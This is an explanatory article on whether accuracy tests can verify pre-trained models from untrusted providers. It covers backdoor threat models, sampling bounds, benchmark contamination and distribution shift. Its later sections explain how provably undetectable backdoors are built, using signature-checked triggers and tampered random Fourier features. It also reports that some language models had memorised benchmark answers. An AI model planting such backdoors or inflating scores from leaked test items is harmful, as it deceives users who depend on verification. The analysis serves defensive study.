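# Can a public test dataset verify a pre-trained model from an untrusted provider?

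## The model, the provider and the acceptance test

Many organisations that use machine learning build products with pre-trained models, which somebody else has already fitted to data, instead of training their own. Suppose a company wants its dashboard cameras to recognise traffic signs. It finds a traffic-sign classifier in a public repository, uploaded by an account it has never dealt with. It tests the classifier on a public dataset of labelled sign photographs, which anyone can obtain, including whoever trained the model. The classifier labels 97% of the photographs correctly, and the company installs it on every camera it ships.

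The 97% accuracy is a rough measure of how the classifier performs on photographs like those in the dataset. It cannot rule out a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately put in the model and that appears only under a condition they chose. The classifier could label every photograph in the dataset exactly as a classifier without a backdoor would, and still classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

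In this example the company is the user, the party that receives a model and decides whether to deploy it. The provider is whoever trained, modified or supplied the model. The camera is an edge device, meaning a device such as a phone, vehicle or sensor that runs a model locally. In its acceptance test, the company measures the model's accuracy on a chosen dataset and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a set threshold.

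### What the company downloads

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, most of them called weights. The notation here comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks. $F_\Theta$ is the classifier, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights and other constants set during training. The input $x$ is a photograph represented as a list of numbers. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each type of sign, and the predicted label is the type with the highest probability.

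Training is the search for weights that make these predictions agree with the correct labels on a training set:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the correct label of example $x_i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from that label. Finding an exact solution is infeasible in practice, so developers use heuristic methods that need a lot of computation. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising stop signs, and the finished file generally contains no such rule to read, only numbers, often millions of them.

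A function can fit its training examples closely and do badly on everything else, so developers measure accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples they kept out of training. A user can fine-tune a pre-trained model by training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, which adapts it to a related task. For example, fine-tuning could turn a classifier of American signs into a classifier of Swedish ones. Because much of the original model carries over, unwanted behaviour may carry over too.

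### Why edge developers use other people's models

The oldest reason for using someone else's pre-trained model is the computation that training requires. In 2017 Gu and colleagues wrote that training a large image network takes weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning an existing one takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. Data can be just as hard to obtain. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that compute in discrete pulses and suit specialised low-power chips. In its scenario, the model's consumer can neither collect enough labelled data nor get the computing power to train such a network, and receives only the finished weights from a provider who keeps the training data private. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a paper on attacks that involve custom edge hardware, describes a user much like this in one of its scenarios, who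 has limited means and downloads a pre-trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists security, privacy, latency and bandwidth as reasons for running a model on the device. The data stay on the device, and it can produce an answer without waiting for a network. The camera maker would care most about latency, because a warning about a stop sign has to come before the junction to be useful.

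Local operation also makes a bad model harder to notice and remove. The operator of a server can log a model's predictions and replace the model centrally. A camera may work offline for months, so nobody at the company sees its predictions. To replace its model, the company has to update each camera, and some may no longer accept updates. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list greater maintenance needs as a drawback of edge deployment and add that a small device may lack the resources for security measures such as intrusion detection.

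The system on the camera also differs slightly from the file that the company received and scored on a workstation. Somebody has to compress the model, often by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, and convert it to a format that the device can run. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) advises developers to version the whole pipeline as one artefact: the model, the preprocessing constants, the quantization settings, the probability thresholds and the logic that handles the output. Small changes in preprocessing or thresholds can significantly alter behaviour in the field.

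The same guide tells developers to plan field monitoring before deployment, and suggests logging summary statistics such as average confidence and rejection rates so that the device doesn't have to keep raw personal data. These statistics can reveal slow changes, such as those caused by an ageing sensor, but a few misread stop signs among millions of correct readings would barely change them.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on defences for on-device inference. Of these, 27 deal with protecting intellectual property, which in practice means preventing people who hold the device from stealing the model. Three address integrity, the heading under which the review describes backdoors. The count leaves out the general literature on backdoor detection, so it understates what a user could draw on. Still, it suggests that edge security research has focused more on preventing model theft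 than on protecting users from harmful models.

### The acceptance rule

The camera maker's decision fits on one line. Accept model $F$ if

$$\mathcal{A}(F, D) \geq a^*$$

where $D$ is the test set, $\mathcal{A}(F, D)$ is the share of its examples that $F$ labels correctly, and $a^*$ is the threshold. With 10,000 photographs and a threshold of 0.95, the company accepts any model that gets at least 9,500 of them right.

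Gu and colleagues made this rule part of their threat model, which states who the attacker is and what each party can do. They consider two situations. In the first, the user outsources training. She sends a provider the training data and the network design, gets the weights back, and checks the model's accuracy on a held-out set that the provider has never seen. She may base the threshold on her knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself, or a service agreement. In the second, she downloads a trained model from an online repository and intends to fine-tune it. Repositories typically offer datasets with their models, so she can check the accuracy on the public validation set, or on a private one if she has it. The camera maker is in the second situation, except that it doesn't fine-tune the model.

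In the same threat model, meeting this rule is also the attacker's first goal. A backdoored model that misses the threshold never reaches a product, so the attacker tries to build one that satisfies $\mathcal{A}(F_{adv}, D) \geq a^*$.

Keeping the test dataset secret would not fix this weakness, because a secret set of ordinary photographs would miss the sticker just as a public one would. In the outsourced case, the attack works even though the attacker has no access to the validation set. A provider who has the test photographs can also train on them, which makes the score less trustworthy as a measure of accuracy, but that is a separate problem.

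*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same rule eight years later. The user approves the model only if its accuracy on held-out validation data exceeds a threshold.

### Backdoor, trigger and the two scores

The attacker's other goal is to change the model's labels for inputs that contain the trigger, which is the feature or other condition that activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues define a function $\mathcal{P}$ that equals 1 for an input with the trigger and 0 for any other. Whenever $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, the backdoored model gives a different label from the one that an honestly trained model of the same design would give. A user rarely has this honestly trained model, called a reference model. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

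This gives two separate measurements. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. An attacker wants both to be high. If no photograph in $D$ contains the trigger, the acceptance test measures only clean accuracy, and $\mathcal{A}(F, D)$ is the same whether the attack success rate is zero or 100%.

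The user also cannot add triggered photographs to the test set, because she does not know the trigger. She is unlikely to meet it by accident either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its glossary that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since otherwise it would damage the model's normal performance and make users suspicious. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note as a trigger, which made their classifier mistake a real stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

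The attacker finds weights that make the standard network both perform its intended task and detect the trigger, so inspecting the network's design would not have revealed the backdoor. An attacker who controlled the design could add a second network to detect the trigger, but the user usually specifies the design and would notice the addition.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Even an honestly trained model can have adversarial examples, which Gu and colleagues liken to bugs. An attacker inserts a backdoor deliberately and can choose an inconspicuous trigger.

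### Four things a user may want to verify

"Verifying a model" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one may say nothing about another.

An acceptance test is suited to checking a claim about ordinary accuracy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier on a small held-out sample of the kind of applicants it expects, which would seem to make it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy.

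The absence of a backdoor is a much larger claim, because it concerns every input the model could receive. The bank's spot checks will miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare among its applicants. Snoogle could design the model so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and then sell customers instructions for making the change. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. Their conclusion depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and a particular kind of backdoor, but the bank's difficulty with rare inputs does not depend on either.

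A user may also want to verify that the file on the camera is the published model a named laboratory released. Accuracy is poor evidence of this, since two different models can get the same score. Hashes and digital signatures are the usual tools. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that a provider running the model on its own servers might quietly answer with a cheaper model than the one the client believes is in use. Proof of the model's identity would settle whether this had happened, but it would not show that the published model was free of backdoors.

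The last property is whether the file is safe as software. Some model formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file, before the model has classified anything. A file containing an excellent traffic-sign classifier can therefore also install malware on the company's workstation. A classifier can also be backdoored when its file contains no executable code, because the backdoor consists only of weights.

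### Malicious, careless and deceived providers

An untrusted provider may be honest, but a malicious one plants the backdoor on purpose. Gu and colleagues assume a malicious provider who can do anything to the training process, including adding examples with false labels, changing the settings of the learning algorithm, and writing the weights by hand.

A careless provider has no such plan. It may have trained on badly labelled photographs, uploaded the wrong version, or reported a score from data it had also used for training. It has not tried to hide these faults, and many will lower the score on a decent dataset. The acceptance test is useful for checking this kind of provider, which may explain some of the confidence people place in it for other providers.

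A deceived provider passes on a backdoor without knowing it. An outsider may have slipped poisoned examples into the training data, or the provider may have fine-tuned a model that already had a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes another case, in which an employee adds a backdoor to the training set and removes the evidence after training, leaving the employer with clean data and a compromised model. A good reputation offers limited protection in such cases, because an honest provider can still be deceived. If the dashboard-camera company installs a backdoored classifier, it becomes a deceived provider to its own customers.

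### What the user can see

The checks a user can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the user can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. With white-box access, the user can inspect the model's complete description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues define the terms this way, but note that the literature often uses them to describe the attacker's access instead. Vassilev and colleagues follow that convention in their taxonomy, where the attacker in a white-box attack has full knowledge of the system.

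The camera maker downloaded the weights, so it has white-box access, but its acceptance test needs only black-box access because it just feeds in photographs and checks the labels that come out. A company that bought the classifier sealed inside a chip could run the same test and get the same 97%. The camera maker could use the weights for further checks, but it would have to do them without a reference model and, unless the repository supplies it, without the data the provider actually trained on.

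## What a test score proves statistically

The camera maker's 97% comes from a limited number of photographs, and another batch from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. Probability theory limits the size of this difference only if the test meets two conditions, and tests on public datasets often meet neither.

### The margin around an average

Let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy, the probability that it correctly labels a new photograph drawn at random from the same source as the test photographs. Nobody can observe $a$, so the company estimates it with $\hat{a}$, the share of $n$ test photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

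Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test example as one toss of a biased coin, which here lands on "correct" with probability $a$. If the examples are independent of one another, the number of correct labels follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in $n$ tosses. This holds for any classifier, whatever is inside it. The chance that the measured accuracy overshoots the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more then shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows:

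$$\Pr(\hat{a} - a \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality for the simple case of right and wrong answers. The same limit applies to undershooting, so the chance of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Call the acceptable risk of an unlucky test set $\delta$. Setting $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

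$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 photographs and a 5% risk, $\ln(2/0.05)$ is about 3.69, and $\varepsilon = \sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. The company can therefore put the true accuracy between 95.6% and 98.4%. The 95% confidence means that if the company repeated the test with many fresh batches, at most one in twenty would give a range that excludes the true accuracy.

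Hoeffding's formula gives a wider range than necessary at high accuracies, because it allows for a fair coin, whose results vary the most. An exact binomial calculation narrows the range to about 96.6% to 97.3%. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. By Hoeffding's formula, a margin of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.8 million.

### When a test finds no failures

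The company may care less about the average than about one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Suppose that this mistake never occurs in the test. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ photographs is

$$(1-p)^n \leq e^{-pn}$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when $p = \ln(20)/n$, which is almost exactly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 photographs, that is 0.03%. If the company's cameras read a million signs a day, they could make up to 300 of these mistakes daily without contradicting the flawless test.

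Langford derives the general version, $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, and warns against the common shortcut of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. After a flawless test the measured deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives a range of zero width, which would imply that 10,000 photographs are enough to know the error rate exactly.

The count $n$ should also include only photographs on which the mistake could occur. If only 200 of the 10,000 photographs show stop signs, $n$ for the stop-sign mistake is 200, and the model could still make that mistake on 1.5% of stop signs.

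Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that a trial did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining trial results, warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is free of the suspected harm. It tells reviewers to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thorough its detection methods were. A larger test set is like a trial with more patients, but it does little to make detection more thorough if the photographs all come from a source in which the trigger hardly ever appears.

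### Rare triggers and deliberate ones

Suppose that, by chance, one sign photograph in a million contains a pattern resembling the attacker's sticker closely enough to activate the backdoor. The probability that a test of 10,000 photographs contains no such pattern is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$$

So there is a 99% chance that a test set of 10,000 photographs contains no triggered example. The company would need about three million photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one. If one did turn up, the company probably wouldn't notice the extra mistake, since a classifier with 97% accuracy already makes about 300 mistakes in 10,000 photographs.

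The average hides the backdoor for the same reason. If a share $q$ of inputs contains the trigger, the overall accuracy is

$$a = (1-q)\,a_{\text{clean}} + q\,a_{\text{trig}}$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean accuracy and $a_{\text{trig}}$ the accuracy on triggered inputs. Even if the backdoor takes $a_{\text{trig}}$ from 100% to zero, the overall accuracy falls by only $q$, here one part in a million. Hoeffding's formula would require nearly two trillion photographs to measure accuracy that finely.

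| Test photographs | Margin on average accuracy (Hoeffding, 95%) | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95%) | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.03% | 99% |
| 100,000 | ±0.43 points | 0.003% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 points | 0.0003% | 37% |

These figures understate the problem because they assume the trigger appears only by chance. A pattern that occurs naturally on one in a million signs would cause about one mistake a day in a fleet that reads a million signs a day. But an attacker can put the pattern on a stop sign with a sticker, and if 5,000 of the company's cameras pass that sign in a day, the backdoor could cause up to 5,000 mistakes.

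The margin of error and the rule of three both describe inputs from the same source as the test photographs. The attacker selects inputs from outside that source, and no value of $n$ limits how often they do it. If the inputs that trigger a backdoor are rare in ordinary data, the test is unlikely to include one. Their rarity hardly hinders the attacker afterwards, because the attacker chooses which inputs to submit. In the formal treatment by Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoor in an accurate model can be undetectable only if triggered inputs make up a vanishing share of ordinary data.

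### When the provider has seen the test

The calculations so far rest on two conditions. The first is that the examples are independent, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his model. The second is that whoever trains the classifier must commit to it without knowledge of the test examples. Langford presents this as an exchange in which a learner hands over a classifier and a verifier then evaluates it on examples the learner has not seen.

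The provider can see the examples in a public dataset before supplying the model. A model that had memorised the public photographs and their labels would score 100%, whatever its accuracy on the road. The formula would still give a margin of 1.4 points, but the model's accuracy on the road could fall far outside it.

This problem is usually called contamination, meaning that the training data includes test items or close copies of them. It can happen by accident when developers collect training data from the internet. The best-documented cases involve language models, which train on huge amounts of web text.

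Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect with a controlled comparison. The public test was GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers commissioned 1,205 new problems from human writers, who used no language models, and called the new set GSM1k. They matched the two sets on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers, then checked the match in several ways:

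- Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for pure guessing.
- People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.
- Two language models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both.

Because the two sets of problems were matched in difficulty, a model that did clearly worse on the new ones had probably benefited from exposure to the old ones. Accuracy fell by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral model families showed a drop at almost every size, as did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, although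 the relationship was only moderate.

A model could still be useful despite the drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved over half of the new problems. However, most of these models came from ordinary developers with ordinary training data, so the drop could be larger than 8% if a provider deliberately trained on the test set.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug in an open-source project that has since been fixed. The model writes its own fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too.

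OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models from different companies for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that they had memorized the problems. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that was missing from the problem statement, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release history.

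OpenAI's engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, including many checks that rejected working fixes. That percentage doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that models found hard. Still, a model that remembers the expected answer can pass a faulty check that a more capable model would fail, so contamination can change how two models rank as well as inflate their scores. The audit did not establish how many points any model had gained this way. Epoch AI has since reviewed the benchmark too, and labels it "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*).

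OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, for which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too. Better models, leaked tasks or both could explain the rise, and a user who has only the score cannot tell which.

### When the test differs from the road

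Even if the provider has never looked at the test set, the score can be misleading, because the test photographs may differ from what the device will see. Researchers call this distribution shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for it using a new test set that should have differed little from the original. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar period of uploads and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels.

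Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error rates on the old set $S$ and the new set $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

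Here $L$ is an error rate, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the sources of the two test sets. Sampling error is about one point with 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drop. The adaptivity term covers what developers gain by tuning their models to the old test set, including by training on it. If adaptivity had been the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the longest time to tune, but they lost slightly less than older ones. That left the distribution term, and the researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

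*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how the harder photographs got into the new test set. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets using the share of crowd workers who agreed that a photograph fitted its label. Only a handful of workers judged each photograph, so some ambiguous ones scored well by luck. More of these ended up in the new set because its pool of candidates contained more ambiguous photographs than ImageNet, which had already been filtered. When 40 workers judged each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

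Labels also account for some of the difference. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 pre-trained models on both sets and again found scores roughly 6 to 14 points lower on the new one. The difference narrowed noticeably when the researchers accepted any valid label for photographs showing more than one thing.

After these corrections, there is little evidence that the models had been tuned to the old test. But a user who requires a minimum score still has reason to worry, because a small, accidental difference in how people selected photographs moved every model's score by several times the 1.4-point sampling margin. The camera maker's public dataset could easily differ by more than that from images of its customers' roads, because of the weather, the lens or the height of the camera.

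Backgrounds alone can have an effect of this size. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) compared classifiers' accuracy on composite images with different backgrounds. The hardest pairing lowered accuracy by about 7 points relative to random pairings, and the drop recurred with photographs not used in earlier composites. The experiment could not establish that a full search found a harder pairing than the hardest of the random ones, so a classifier may encounter a background nearly this difficult by chance.

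### A private test set

The company can deal with both contamination and distribution shift by collecting its own test set. It could take photographs from its own cars, label 10,000 of them and keep them private. The provider cannot have trained on these photographs, which restores the order that Langford requires. They also come from the roads, lenses and weather in which the classifier will work. If the company takes them over many drives, so that they don't all show the same few signs, the 1.4-point margin then fairly describes what the score can establish.

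A test set is easier to keep secret when the model runs locally. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the companies' servers, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked. The camera maker can avoid this exposure by running its test on a computer with no network connection.

The main disadvantage of a private test is the work needed to create it. OpenAI recommends privately written tests after its experience with SWE-bench Verified, but describes them as resource-intensive. A company that downloaded a model because it lacked labelled data may struggle to collect and label even 10,000 photographs, although testing requires far fewer than training would.

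A private test set can also become less reliable with reuse. If the company tests 20 classifiers and keeps the best, part of the winner's score may be luck. To account for this, Langford divides the risk $\delta$ among the candidates. For 20 candidates and 10,000 photographs, this widens the margin from 1.4 points to 1.8. The adjustment assumes that the company fixed the list before it saw any results. A provider who receives the score, adjusts the model and submits it again gradually learns about the test set, and dividing $\delta$ in this way doesn't correct for that.

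A private test gives a much better estimate of $a_{\text{clean}}$ than a public test does. It provides no information about $a_{\text{trig}}$, because the attacker has no reason to put a sticker on a real sign until the cameras are in use.

### Faults that a test catches

An acceptance test reliably rejects bad models that nobody has disguised. Suppose the company requires 95% accuracy on 10,000 suitable photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a classifier with a true accuracy of 93% passes with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about one in 3,000. At 90%, the bound is $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. The test is weak only near the threshold. For example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 94.8% would pass nearly one time in five.

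Broken models usually fall much further below the threshold than this. If the provider's list of sign names is off by one place, so that every answer gets the next sign's name, accuracy drops to almost zero and a few dozen photographs are enough to reveal the fault. A damaged file, an unfinished training run or a program that swaps the red and blue channels of each image can also cause a large drop. A public dataset is often good enough to detect such faults, because the drop is far larger than the effects of contamination or shift.

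Public tests can also identify a clearly worse model even when the absolute scores are unreliable. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the order of the models hardly changed between the old and new photographs. AlexNet, a network from 2012, came 64th on both. A company that compares two honest classifiers on ImageNet will therefore probably choose the better one, even if both do worse in use. The order is less dependable when conditions change more sharply. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images altered by gradually increasing amounts, found that rankings can change with the strength of the alteration, and that a single average hides this.

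The comparison is also valid only if neither provider trained on the test. The leaderboard models in the study by Zhang and colleagues looked competitive on the public problems but did substantially worse on the new ones. A provider with a weak sign classifier could get the same advantage by training on the public photographs, and the company would need its own photographs to detect this.

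## Proofs that a backdoor can escape testing

Instead of drawing test photographs at random, the camera maker could write a program that sends the classifier strange inputs and uses its answers to search for suspicious behaviour. The sampling bounds don't limit such a search, because the program chooses its own inputs. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no search of feasible length will expose. In some kinds of network, even reading all the weights won't reveal it.

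### What "undetectable" means

Many papers call a backdoor undetectable because it evaded the detectors that existed at the time. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this practice leads attackers and defenders to keep countering each other's methods, and they instead offer a formal definition with three procedures. Train, the honest procedure, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$. Backdoor, its malicious counterpart, returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key $bk$. Activate takes an ordinary input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$.

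Suppose the classifier gives only two answers, $+1$ for a stop sign and $-1$ for anything else. The altered input has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|x - x'\| \leq \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The first condition limits the alteration to at most $\gamma$ by some chosen measure of distance. The second requires the alteration to reverse the answer. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, whoever holds the key can reverse the answer on practically any input, whereas a sticker that works only on stop signs would be a more limited backdoor.

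Undetectability is a further requirement. Imagine that a referee secretly runs either Train or Backdoor and passes the resulting classifier to a testing program $A$, which outputs 1 if it finds signs of a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program $A$ satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key in that a larger $n$ makes the backdoor harder to detect. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$, so the program flags honest models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

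The strength of this guarantee depends on what $A$ can see. White-box undetectability must hold even if $A$ can inspect the classifier's internals, while black-box undetectability must hold only if $A$ is limited to querying it. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a third, weaker version, in which $A$ learns only averages over the data, such as the expected error. The acceptance test estimates such an average, so an attacker who expects no other check needs only this weakest version.

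The definition compares Backdoor with a particular Train, so how easily an attacker can hide a backdoor depends on the choice of Train. Hiding one is easier if honest models are already hard to understand.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a backdoor from a simple checksum. The backdoored model computes $n$ bits from each input and compares them with a secret pattern. If all the bits match, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. An ordinary photograph matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. For $n = 2{,}048$, the chance that any of 10,000 photographs matches is less than one in $10^{612}$. An attacker who knows the pattern can make any 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph match by changing about 2,000 of its roughly 150,000 numbers.

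Anyone who reads the model can use the checksum backdoor, because the model contains the pattern. A digital signature scheme removes this weakness by using two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature but cannot feasibly produce one, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

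In the full construction, the backdoored model treats every input as a message that may carry a signature, for instance in its least significant digits:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer the attacker chose} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model contains only the verification key, and the attacker keeps the signing key.

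To prove this, suppose that somebody without the signing key finds an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ give different answers. By the definition of $\tilde{h}$, that input carries a valid signature, so the finder has forged one. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody can do this in feasible time.

This argument applies to any test set that someone without the key could assemble, whether the photographs are public or private, drawn at random or designed by a search program. If the two models answered differently on one of the photographs, that photograph would be the forgery that the proof rules out. The backdoored classifier therefore gives the same answer as the original to every photograph and gets the same score. A reference model would not help, because the proof holds even if the tester can also query the original $h$.

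This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier and doesn't require the training data, so an attacker could download a good traffic-sign classifier, add the backdoor and upload the modified model under another name.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that examples of triggered inputs do not help anyone make new ones. If the bank in the loan example found one doctored application that its classifier had wrongly approved, it would have strong evidence against the classifier, but it still could not produce another triggered application or predict what one would look like.

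This backdoor is a more plausible threat to the bank than to the camera maker. A loan applicant can type in exact digits, but a camera photographs a printed sticker in changing light and from changing distances, which would probably corrupt a signature encoded in exact pixel values. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some disturbance, but they do not show that a sticker on a road sign could carry such a signature.

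The guarantee also does not cover a user who inspects the model's internals. Such a user still couldn't find a triggered input, but might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, because ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may reveal the backdoor. They show that a four-layer network can check signatures, so adding the check to a deep classifier need not make it any deeper. They expect the resulting network to look more natural, but could not prove that an inspector would miss the backdoor.

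### Backdoors that survive inspection

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a special kind of network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, $\langle g_i, x \rangle$ is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the input $x$, and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

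The malicious provider runs this training faithfully on the user's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Every $g_i$ still looks Gaussian, but its inner product with the secret key, $\langle g_i, bk \rangle$, is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 1/2 or 3/2. When the attacker adds the key to an input, every cosine therefore shifts by an odd number of half-turns and changes sign. The sum then changes sign, which reverses the answer.

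Even an inspector who has every weight, the training data and the random numbers themselves would have to notice this hidden relation, which is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a one-layer network that uses the more common ReLU function instead of the cosine. That backdoor is hard to detect because sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random-looking data vary unusually.

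These results cover a narrow class of networks that excludes the usual kind, in which developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a key to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to obtain the key, then use the backdoor themselves.

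In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a more basic weakness in the Fourier construction. They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its maker no advantage over anyone else. The keyless attack must also work on honestly trained networks of this kind, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. A user of such a network therefore faces much the same danger whether or not the provider tampered with it.

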